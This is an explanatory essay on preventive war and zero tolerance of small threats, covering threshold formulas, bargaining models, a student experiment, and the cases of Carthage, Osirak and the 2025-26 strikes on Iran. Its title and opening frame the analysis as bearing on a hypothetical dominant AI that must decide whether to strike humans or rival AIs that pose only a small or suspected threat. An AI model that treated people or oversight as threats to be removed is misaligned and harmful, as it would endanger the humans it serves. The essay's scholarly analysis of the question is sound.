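# Preventive war, the one percent doctrine and Stalin's purges: what zero tolerance of small threats suggests about a dominant AI

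## What does it mean to act against a threat that is small or only suspected?

Powerful states and rulers have often used force against rivals who could barely hurt them or people they only suspected. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, after the Carthaginians had handed over their weapons. According to one journalist, US Vice President Dick Cheney said in late 2001 that if there was even a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States should respond as if it were certain. During Stalin's purges, the Soviet police shot hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had plotted nothing.

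Acting against a small or merely suspected threat is most puzzling when a dominant power does it, meaning an actor that no rival, or likely coalition of rivals, could defeat at present. A dominant power still faces a residual threat, which is the small chance that it will one day lose its position. It can live with that chance or try to remove it. Zero tolerance is the policy of acting against every suspected threat, however unlikely or weak. A dominant AI would face the same choice. The term here means a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems acting as one, with that kind of superiority over humans and other AIs.

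### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be more dangerous later, though no attack is imminent. In a preemptive war, it attacks because it believes the other side is about to. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), distinguishes the two by what the attacker wants. A preempting state would rather have no war, but it thinks one is coming and wants the advantage of striking first. A state waging preventive war wants to fight soon to escape the risk of a worse war later, reasoning that Levy sums up as "better now than later".

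Levy uses "preventive" only for military responses to an adverse shift in relative military power. Other scholars also apply it to responses to a feared loss of prestige or breakdown of international order. Levy objects that such a broad label makes it harder to find out what caused any particular war. He is also uneasy about calling a whole war preventive, because most wars have several causes and he can think of none for which the preventive motive was enough by itself. Calling a war preventive is therefore a claim about motive, which historians can dispute case by case. Stalin's purges were not a war, so the term applies to them only by analogy.

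The distinction affects whether a war is lawful. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 would make a state wait until it was attacked. The United Nations High-level Panel, which reported on collective security in 2004, took the older customary view that a threatened state may strike first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Where the danger is real but not imminent, the panel wanted the state to take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there will by definition be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. The panel argued that "Allowing one to so act is to allow all", so it accepted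 preventive force only with the Council's authorisation.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) classed the operation as preventive and unlawful because Iran was five to ten years away from a missile that could reach America, there was no sign of an imminent attack on American forces, and the two allies had been preparing for months. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, claimed the threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran, and Iran would then hit American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) objects that this argument rests one uncertain prediction on another. If there were an 80 percent chance that Israel would strike, and then an 80 percent chance that Iran would respond by hitting American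 forces, the chance of both would be only 64 percent. The more damaging objection is that Washington had planned the Israeli attack jointly with Israel, so it could hardly cite its own operation as the source of the danger.

The State Department's lawyers later justified the strikes differently. Their April 2026 memorandum, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), describes the strikes as the latest round of an existing armed conflict, fought in defence of both Israel and the United States. Lewis and Zengerle (2026) report in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades* that the department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made the same argument. Rubio claimed that the threat was imminent, while Rubinstein denied that a new war had begun. Neither argument relies on a right to preventive war, which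 suggests that it is still damaging to call a war preventive.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made a similar distinction in 1625, long before the Charter. In a passage that Liberty Fund reprints in *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, he wrote that dread of a neighbour's growing strength does not justify war. He required the attacker to be morally certain that the neighbour has sufficient forces and fully intends to use them. This test is demanding because intentions are much harder to observe than armies. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the philosopher Randall Dipert agrees that the morality of striking first depends on how well the attacker can justify its belief in the threat. But he is less restrictive, concluding that some preventive wars will meet the standard of evidence wherever one sets it.

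Some people think the distinction is overdrawn. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report prepared for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes much of it as more "a strong moral preference" than an analytic line. This is partly right, because imminence comes in degrees, and a government can believe both that war is near and that delay favours the enemy. But Levy's contrast of motives still holds. A state that fears next week's attack has a reason to stand down if the enemy demobilises, whereas a state that fears the enemy's growth over the next ten years may see the demobilisation as its best opportunity to attack.

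### Unlikely, weak, or weak for now

People who call a threat small may mean that it is unlikely, that it is weak, or that it is weak now but growing. An unlikely threat would do terrible harm if it came, but it probably will not come. Cheney's nuclear scientists are an example. A weak threat comes from an enemy who may be real and hostile but could do little damage, such as a city that has given up its arms. A growing threat could do little damage today but a great deal in ten years. A rival can count as growing without overtaking the stronger state. Levy points out that even a limited gain can trigger an attack if it carries the rival over an important military threshold, and his clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons.

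Each kind of small threat calls for different evidence. Judging whether a threat is unlikely requires knowing the other side's plans and intentions, which it will hide if it can. Weakness is easier to judge, because an observer can often count ships and soldiers. Judging whether a threat will grow requires forecasting both strength and intentions, since a rival that becomes strong may still have no wish to attack. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. For example, "They are too weak to hurt us" is a fair reply to someone who fears an attack this year, but it doesn't address the fear of what the same enemy will be able to do in twenty years.

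"Suspected" describes the evidence for a threat, not its size. A ruler may suspect a serious conspiracy or a trivial one, and in both cases he has to estimate how likely it is to exist.

### How likely must a threat be before acting is worth it?

Suppose an actor is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and will strike, and L the loss if it does. The actor gives up C by acting and removes a share e of the risk, where e ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the risk is eliminated).

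If the actor does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still faces the part of the risk that the action failed to remove, so its expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is better when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

p × e × L > C

The action threshold is the probability at which the two sides are equal, the lowest at which acting is worth the cost:

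p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose that acting brings a certain loss of 50, the threat would bring a loss of 1,000, and acting removes half the risk. Acting is then better when the probability of the threat is above p* = 50 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.10, or 10 percent. At a probability of 20 percent, the expected loss is 200 from waiting and 50 + 100 = 150 from acting, so the actor should act. At 4 percent, it is 40 from waiting and 50 + 20 = 70 from acting, so the actor should wait.

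For the threshold to fall to 1 percent, e × L has to be 100 times C. If C is the same and the action is still half effective, the loss would have to be 10,000 instead of 1,000. This condition is demanding, but a nuclear explosion in a city might well meet it if C were small and the action effective, as with an arrest. It is much less clear whether an invasion could meet it. Full zero tolerance, under which any probability above zero justifies action, requires C to be zero or the loss to be infinite.

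The formula also treats an unlikely threat differently from a weak one. If an attack is less likely, p falls but the threshold, p*, stays the same. If the enemy is so weak that it could inflict a loss of only 60, e × L is 30, which is less than the actor would lose by acting, and p* rises above 100 percent. The actor should then leave the enemy alone even if an attack is certain.

The value of C depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that 45 of the 50 units fall on the people attacked and only 5 on the attacker. An attacker who ignores the suffering of others will put C at 5, and its threshold will drop from 10 percent to 1 percent even though the danger hasn't changed. A very low threshold can therefore reflect indifference to the victims as easily as fear. The value of e can also be negative, because force that turns bystanders into enemies adds to the risk. In that case, no probability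 is high enough to justify using force.

The calculation so far compares a strike with doing nothing, but those are rarely the only options. Suppose that deterrence costs 10 and removes 40 percent of the risk. A strike then costs 40 more than deterrence and removes only a further 10 percent of the risk, so it is the better choice only when p × 0.1 × 1,000 exceeds 40. That requires p to be above 40 percent, four times the threshold when the only alternative is doing nothing. The United Nations panel's criteria for the use of force address many of the same considerations. They include the seriousness of the threat, whether every non-military option has been explored, and whether action has a reasonable chance of success without consequences worse than those of inaction.

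The formula has no term for imminence, which matters only indirectly, because evidence tends to improve and alternatives run out as an attack gets closer. An actor that trusted its own estimate of p would therefore find the law on preventive war too strict. The best reason for the strictness is that such estimates are often wrong, and that every other state would claim the same right to rely on its own estimates.

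### Striking the harmless and sparing the dangerous

An actor with uncertain evidence can err by acting against someone harmless (a false positive) or by sparing someone dangerous (a miss). Suppose a ruler has 1,000 suspects, of whom 10 are plotting against him. His informers' evidence is of some use, but it makes some harmless people look guiltier than some of the plotters. He has to choose how much evidence is enough to act on. With invented but reasonable numbers, his options might look like this.

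| The ruler acts on | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Harmless people struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Slight evidence | 9 | 1 | 200 |
| No evidence at all | 10 | 0 | 990 |

With the same evidence, he cannot reduce one error without increasing the other. If he sets a lower bar for acting, he catches more plotters but also more innocent people who resemble them. Acting on slight evidence instead of strong evidence catches three more plotters but adds 180 harmless victims, and catching the last plotter adds another 790. Only better information can reduce both errors, because it makes plotters easier to distinguish from innocent people.

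An actor whose action threshold is a 10 percent chance of danger accepts, in the most doubtful cases it acts on, nine harmless targets for each dangerous one. At a threshold of 1 percent, it accepts ninety-nine. Grotius's standard of moral certainty puts the threshold near 100 percent, so a state that follows it will almost never attack a harmless neighbour but will sometimes wait too long to act against a dangerous one.

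Missing a real plotter is also a more visible error than killing a harmless man. The plotter's attack reveals the mistake, whereas a man who has been shot can't show that he would have stayed harmless, and the quiet after his death looks the same as success. An actor that learns only from the errors it can see will keep lowering the level of suspicion it requires before acting.

### Attitudes to risk and to time

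Real actors are rarely risk-neutral. Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. A householder with a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 faces an average loss of $10. She will pay up to $10 for full insurance if she is risk-neutral, but may pay $15 if she is risk-averse.

Risk aversion can favor either striking or waiting. It would favor striking, as a form of insurance, if a strike carried a known loss and removed the whole danger. But Levy observes that preventive war is a gamble, as is inaction in the face of decline. In the worked example, the strike removes only half the risk, so the worst outcome is a loss of 1,050 after striking, compared with 1,000 after waiting. An actor that cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would therefore wait.

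The discount factor accounts for time. It is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's gains and losses count relative to this period's, and a patient actor has a factor near 1. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a loss of 1,000 ten years away counts as about 349 today; with 0.99, it counts as about 904. If acting still means a loss of 50 now, the threshold is about 29 percent for the less patient actor and about 11 percent for the more patient one.

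Levy suggests that elections may shorten leaders' time horizons, since a leader suffers politically for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to a successor. However, a more patient actor is not always readier to strike. The example assumes that all the harm from striking is immediate, while a patient actor also gives more weight to later consequences, such as a long occupation or a lasting grudge.

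## Why would a state start a war now over a danger that lies in the future?

In the threshold formula, a threat is a given, like the risk of a flood, and the actor decides whether to protect itself. But a rival state can negotiate. If its growth alarms a stronger neighbour, it has good reason to offer concessions while it is still weak, since it would probably lose a war. An explanation of preventive war therefore has to show both why a declining state would want to fight and why the two sides cannot settle.

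### What strengthens the preventive motive

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy proposed that the motive for preventive war is stronger if leaders expect their state to decline quickly, end up far behind, face a war later, and win a war now with acceptable losses. The decline is relative, so a state that becomes better armed every year can still have this motive if its rival is arming faster. Levy also stressed that leaders act on their perception of the trend, which may be wrong.

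The case for starting a war now depends heavily on how likely a later war seems. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he believed a war to be "unavoidable and: the sooner the better". Once a leader is sure that war is coming, the only question left is when to fight it. Levy presumes that statesmen who call a war inevitable really mean that it is very likely. But if the chance of war is 80 percent, there is still a one in five chance that waiting would avoid it altogether.

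Weak states rarely fight preventive wars, even though they may have the most to fear from the future, because they lack a good chance of winning now. A state in decline can look for allies or try to revive its industry instead. Levy's working hypothesis is that great powers distrust alliances as a long-term answer, because allies change their minds and an alliance doesn't stop the rival from growing. A strike might deal with the source of the danger, but he adds that the source is often economic, and a strike on an army may do little about that.

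### The bargain that ought to exist

Levy's conditions explain why a state might prefer war to doing nothing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why it would prefer war to a deal. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30. The costs of war make such a deal possible, because the two sides can share the $40 they would lose by fighting.

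More generally, let p be the probability that state A would beat state B, and let a and b be the losses that A and B would suffer from fighting, whoever won, as shares of the prize. Both states prefer peace if A's share lies between p − a and p + b. As long as fighting causes such losses, this range is never empty. Fearon assumed that the states could divide the prize finely, but Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows that the puzzle remains without that assumption. Two states that want the same indivisible thing could draw lots for it, at the same odds as a war, and avoid the losses from fighting.

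Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the burdens of war to their soldiers and citizens. For the rest, he thinks a bargain can fail in two main ways. A state may hide how strong or determined it is, so that its opponent misjudges what it will accept. Or both states may see a good bargain but have no way to make each other keep it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it lies behind preventive war. It can arise even when the two sides agree on who is stronger today and who will be stronger in ten years, because the shift they both expect is what causes it.

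### Why the bargain fails

A rising state would gladly promise to make modest demands later if that saved it from attack now. But once it has grown, it can get better terms by threatening war, and no higher authority will hold it to its promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it gives the promise little weight. The rising state can still make concessions now, but it cannot give up more than everything currently in dispute. If that is worth less to the declining state than what it expects to gain by fighting now, the declining state will attack, even though both sides would have given something up to avoid the war.

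In Fearon's model, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. Levy, by contrast, made the chance of a later war one of his four conditions. Fearon's version makes the preventive motive broader and harder to address, because a rival that never intends to attack can still provoke a war just by becoming strong enough to demand better terms.

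Lack of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because hardly any states have an enforcer above them and most are at peace. Powell worked out when it leads to war. He compares the shift in power over one period with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total prize after subtracting what each side could expect to get by fighting. War follows if:

δ × F(next period) − F(now) > surplus

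Here F is what the rising state could expect to gain by fighting and δ is the discount factor. The shift in power has to be both large and rapid, because a slow one gives the rising state time to make concessions as it grows. Powell finds the same condition in preemptive war, where a state that waits gives its enemy the advantage of striking first. The condition also appears in models of coups and civil wars, so the bargainers do not have to be states.

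### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period, and a war causes each side a one-time loss of 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1 = 0.7. If it waits, its chance falls to p2 next period and stays there. The winner keeps the prize permanently, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today with a discount factor of 0.9.

War today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining state and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to the rising one. A permanent 70–30 split would give them 7 and 3, so both prefer it to war.

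Suppose that p2 is 0.4. From next period, war would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the declining state, and the rising state will offer it no more than that, so the 70–30 split will not last. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize this period, the declining state can get at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 by waiting. War now gives it 6, so it fights.

Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 × p2 − 1), or 0.1 + 9 × p2, which is less than 6 if p2 is below about 0.656. The declining state therefore fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 4.4 percentage points.

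If the discount factor is 0.99, the stream of prizes is worth 100 and war today is worth 69. Waiting is worth at most 0.01 + 99 × p2, so the state fights if p2 falls below about 0.697, a drop of about a third of a percentage point. The more patient state fights over a much smaller shift because it gives more weight to the later periods in which it would have to accept worse terms.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. War causes a single loss of 1, which is a tenth of the total prize for the less patient state but only a hundredth for the more patient one. The rising state also makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's main version, the declining state makes the offers and war permanently destroys a share of the prize. The table gives the value of p2 below which the declining state fights, starting from 0.7.

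| Who keeps the savings from peace, and what war costs | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | Limit as δ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state; each side loses 1, once | 0.656 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| Declining state; each side loses 1, once | 0.456 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Declining state; war destroys a tenth of the prize for good | 0.543 | 0.585 | 0.589 |

Patience makes war more likely in every row, but the effect is limited in the last one, where even the most patient declining state will tolerate a drop of up to 11 percentage points. Patience is therefore most dangerous when the damage from war is brief and the rising state can dictate terms.

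The example also assumes that both sides know all these numbers, that neither minds risk, and that victory is permanent. If a defeated rival could recover, a war today would be worth less than 6, and the declining state would accept a larger shift before fighting.

### When guarding costs more than fighting

A dominant power may face no rival that is about to catch up, but Powell describes a separate mechanism for war that requires no shift in power. Most models of war count the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of staying armed. When that cost is included, a state that can deter its enemy may still prefer to attack, because victory would spare it from having to keep paying for deterrence indefinitely.

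Powell gives the example of a 1953 letter from President Dwight Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the expense, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

Powell shows that even if attacking gives no military advantage, at least one of two very patient states prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms. For example, if war would destroy 10 percent and they spend 12 percent between them, at least one prefers to fight. Patience again favours war, because future arms spending counts for more. Arms spending of 0.05 a year forever has a present value of 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 5 at 0.99.

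Suppose a dominant state has 0.9 of the resources in a world of two states and spends 0.05 a period on deterring the other, which leaves it 0.85 a period in peace. If it went to war, it would have a 0.98 chance of winning, taking over its rival's resources and disarming. If it lost, it would lose everything. If war destroys a tenth of all resources, the state can expect 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 a period from fighting, so it attacks if it is patient enough. If war destroys 15 percent, it can expect only 0.833, so it doesn't attack.

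Much of the gain here comes from taking the rival's resources. If the dominant state could use only its own resources after the war, it would expect about 0.79 a period and would prefer peace. An attack would be worthwhile for the savings alone only if the war destroyed less than about 3.6 percent of its resources. The example also assumes that the state has no other rivals. A state with several enemies has to keep most of its army after defeating one, so eliminating a single weak rival saves it little.

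This mechanism fits a dominant power better than the shifting-power model does. Such a power is likely to win, and a remaining threat could force it to stay on guard indefinitely. But the argument holds only if staying on guard is a greater burden than war, so a power that can guard itself with little effort has no reason to strike under this argument.

### When the rival can arm in secret

In Fearon's model the balance of power shifts by itself, as it might if one economy grew faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts instead result from a state's decision to invest in its military. This changes the analysis because the other side can threaten to attack if it sees the investment being made.

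If the stronger state can fully see whether the weaker one is arming, neither needs to fight. The weaker state knows that a serious attempt to arm would bring an attack before the weapons were ready, so it does not try, and the stronger state has no reason to attack. As Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, preventive war over a military build-up therefore requires uncertainty about whether the build-up is happening.

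If arming is hard to detect, the weaker state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once it is too late to prevent. The stronger state knows this, so a lack of evidence no longer reassures it. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the stronger state may attack without conclusive evidence that its rival is arming, and they have used this argument to discuss the causes of the Iraq war.

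In the worked example, even a small suspicion can be enough for the stronger state to start a war. Suppose that its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.4 if its rival is secretly arming and will stay at 0.7 if it is not. The discount factor is 0.9. In either case, the rival offers the whole prize this period to avoid war, whether to save itself or to gain time to arm. Waiting is then worth 3.7 to the stronger state if the rival is arming and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 if it is not. War is worth 6, so the stronger state attacks if it thinks the probability of secret arming is above about 15 percent. At that threshold, if its estimates are accurate, roughly 85 of every 100 rivals it attacks will not be arming.

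A rival suspected of arming cannot easily save itself even if it is innocent, because a guilty rival could make the same concessions. An innocent rival needs a way to prove that it is not arming, so inspections can do more than concessions to prevent war.

### What people do in the laboratory

Historians can rarely tell what would have happened if a rival had been growing more slowly or could have made a binding promise. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied these conditions in an experiment with 470 students in Nanjing. Each round paired a rising player with a declining one and had up to two stages. In each stage, the rising player proposed how to divide 10 tokens, and the declining player accepted or fought. If they fought, the round ended, both players lost tokens and the winner received 20.

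In the baseline version, the declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second, and a fight cost each player 5 tokens. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could offer only 10 tokens in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so theory predicts war every time. With a 70 percent chance of winning in the first stage, fighting was worth only 9 tokens to the declining player, so a peaceful deal was possible.

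| Version of the game | Prediction | Rounds with an early fight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Early chance of winning cut to 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise for stage two is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner and same roles for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

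A larger shift in power, cheaper fighting and the lack of binding promises all led to more early fights, as the theory predicts. But the theory predicts certain war in some conditions and certain peace in others, and the actual differences were much smaller. Binding promises prevented fewer fights than predicted, partly because rising players often promised too little. Declining players fought in 31.8 percent of cases when the two offers totalled at least 11 tokens, and in 59.8 percent when they totalled less.

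Conversation halved the rate of early fighting, though it should have made no difference because nothing the students said was binding. Many of the pairs that talked seem to have settled on an equal split. This is encouraging but weak evidence about states, because the students in the main versions earned about $10 on average, and a cautious student might well prefer a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11. The experiment is better evidence that the commitment problem affects behaviour than that it makes war unavoidable.

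Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the effect of patience with a game in which bargaining strength changed over time. People usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but his model predicts that they will cooperate less in this setting, because a longer future makes the commitment problem worse. Abbink and colleagues report that his results supported the prediction.

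### What restores a bargain

If the commitment problem causes a war, easing the problem should make the war less likely, and one way to ease it is to slow the shift in power. In the worked example with a discount factor of 0.9, war follows if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in a single period. If the chance falls by no more than 4 percentage points a period, the same total decline can happen over eight periods without war. The rising state has to give up 96 percent of the prize in the first period, but it can accept this because its share will grow as it gets stronger.

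A guarantee makes a promise about the future believable. In Fearon's model, war occurs only because no third party can enforce the agreement. A dominant power's promises are hard to guarantee because nobody else is strong enough to enforce them. A weak rival that disarms in return for safety has to rely on the goodwill of the state it fears.

Inspection helps if the danger comes from weapons that the rival chooses to build, because it makes the build-up visible and the threat of attack can then deter it. But inspection is not much use when the shift in power comes from economic growth, which it cannot stop.

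### Weak rivals that are not growing

In the shifting-power model, a dominant state has no reason to attack a rival that is weak and will stay weak. Suppose the dominant state would win with probability 0.99 both now and later, with the other numbers as before. War is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 to it. The rival can match this by giving up 89 percent of the prize every period, and it would rather do so than fight. The resulting peace is very unequal, but there is no commitment problem because the balance of power will not change.

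Even a little growth by the rival complicates this. If the dominant state's chance of winning will fall from 0.99 to 0.97, waiting is worth at most 8.83, slightly less than war. The rival already gives up nearly everything, so it has almost nothing left to offer the dominant state in compensation for even a small shift. Taken literally, the model implies that a dominant power should attack over a smaller change than a state with a narrow lead. But the gain from attacking is less than 1 percent, so almost any drawback of war that the model leaves out would cancel it. Levy expects the preventive motive to weaken when a state is far ahead of a weak but growing opponent, because the state's position faces no immediate threat.

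The remaining factor, the effort of guarding against the rival, will usually be small, for the same reason that the rival is easy to defeat. The exception is a rival that is weak in most respects but might obtain one weapon capable of enormous harm. Watching such a rival indefinitely could take a lot of effort even if defeating it would be easy.

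## What happened when states struck rivals early?

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from getting a nuclear bomb, and Israel and the United States gave the same reason for bombing Iran in 2025. Carthage had no prospect of getting a comparable weapon when Rome attacked it in 149 BC, so that war is harder to explain as a response to danger.

### Rome and Carthage, 149–146 BC

Carthage, a trading city in what is now Tunisia, fought two long wars against Rome for control of the western Mediterranean, and lost the second in 201 BC. The peace treaty took away its overseas territory and all but ten of its warships, required it to pay Rome in silver for fifty years, and barred it from going to war without Rome's permission. Masinissa, king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome, took advantage of this ban to raid and seize Carthaginian land.

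In 151 BC, Carthage raised an army of about 31,000 men and broke its treaty with Rome by marching against the Numidian king Masinissa. The Numidians destroyed the army near the town of Oroscopa, which showed that Carthage could not defeat a regional king, let alone Rome.

The senator Cato the Elder pressed hardest for war with Carthage. He argued for a preventive war because Carthage had recovered its wealth and might in time recover its strength. The biographer Plutarch, writing some 250 years later, says Cato dropped fresh figs on the floor of the Senate and remarked that the country where they grew was only three days' sail away. Another senator, Scipio Nasica, replied that Romans needed a rival to fear if they were to stay disciplined. The Greek historian Polybius, who was with the Roman army when Carthage fell, thought the Romans had decided on war long before and were waiting for a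 pretext that would look respectable abroad.

Historians doubt that fear alone explains the war. Some stress the glory and plunder that a consul could expect from a rich city. Others suspect that politicians used Carthage as a bogeyman regardless of its real strength, or that Rome worried about what would happen in Africa after the death of Masinissa, who was nearly ninety. They have reached no consensus, and the evidence is poor. Polybius's account of these years survives only in fragments, while Plutarch and the historian Appian wrote long afterwards, knowing the outcome.

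When the Roman army sailed in 149 BC, Carthage surrendered unconditionally and sent 300 children of leading families as hostages. The Senate promised the Carthaginians their freedom, their laws and their land. The consuls then demanded the city's weapons, and Carthage handed over, by Appian's count, 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults. Once Carthage had disarmed, the consuls ordered the inhabitants to abandon the city and settle about ten miles from the sea, which would have ruined a people who lived by trade. The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out for three years against some 40,000 to 50,000 Roman troops. In 146 BC the Romans stormed the city, destroyed it and enslaved about 50,000 survivors.

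Carthage never threatened Rome again, so by Cato's standard the war succeeded. Rome caused much of the war's difficulty, because the consuls ordered the Carthaginians to leave their city after they had already surrendered. The surrender also created a commitment problem, because Carthage could not hold the Senate to its promise without weapons.

It is much less clear that Rome removed a real danger. If Appian's figures are even roughly right, Carthage was better armed than its defeat in Numidia suggests, which could have alarmed a nervous senator. But Carthage had kept the peace with Rome for fifty years, and its one breach of the treaty was a war against Numidia, a neighbour that kept taking its land.

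### Osirak, 1981

In the 1970s, France sold Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, which stood near Baghdad. Reactors produce plutonium, and a state that can extract enough of it can make a bomb. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that this history led some Israeli officials to see the Iraqi programme as an extremely serious threat. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and "another Holocaust would have happened".

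The evidence available in 1981 was less alarming. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, was monitoring it. If Iraq had diverted plutonium and the inspectors had noticed, France would probably have cut off the fuel.

Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The Israeli raid was a clear success as a military operation.

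Defenders of Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor say that it stopped an Iraqi bomb. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later led Israeli military intelligence, has argued that Iraq never fully resumed its nuclear programme. Iraq did lose the reactor, and France refused to help the programme any further.

Research in Iraqi sources provides strong evidence against this claim. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The American Conservative's *Attacking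 Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how extensive the programme was, which is hard to reconcile with Yadlin's account.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a state wins the military operation but makes itself less secure in the long run. In the threshold formula, e is the share of the risk that an action removes. In a case like this, e would be positive for the first few years and negative later.

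The raid may explain only part of the increase, because Saddam had other reasons to want a bomb in the 1980s, including a long war with Iran and Israel's own nuclear weapons. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq did not intend to produce weapons plutonium at Osirak but wanted to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors. Israel seems to have been wrong more about how soon Iraq would become a danger than about its interest in a bomb.

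### Iran, 2025–2026

To make a bomb from uranium, a state has to enrich it, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that it did not mean Iran had one (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, but Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful. Outsiders therefore had much better information about Iran's uranium than about its intentions.

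They also had inspectors visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing prevented the visit, according to a Reuters account cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). Nobody from the agency has seen the plant, and its exact location is still unconfirmed.

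Israel attacked that night, striking nuclear facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Its armed forces called the operation "preemptive", but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that Israel had not given a clear legal justification, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech seemed to appeal to preventive self-defence. "Preventive" is more accurate, since the stated danger was a future bomb. The United States joined during the twelve-day war, and the two allies bombed the main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

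The extent of the damage from the strikes is still disputed. President Donald Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said it was closer to two years. Nobody has been able to check these estimates on the ground, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and later readmitted inspectors only to undamaged facilities. European governments responded by restoring United Nations sanctions.

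On 27 February 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or say where the stockpile was. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) says the agency had resorted to satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored enriched material. The inspectors could not tell what the traffic was for. Talks in Geneva had ended without a deal the day before the report.

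Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February. Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the June strikes had obliterated the programme, unless Iran had rebuilt very quickly. Either way, the two governments decided that they had to fight again only about eight months after those strikes.

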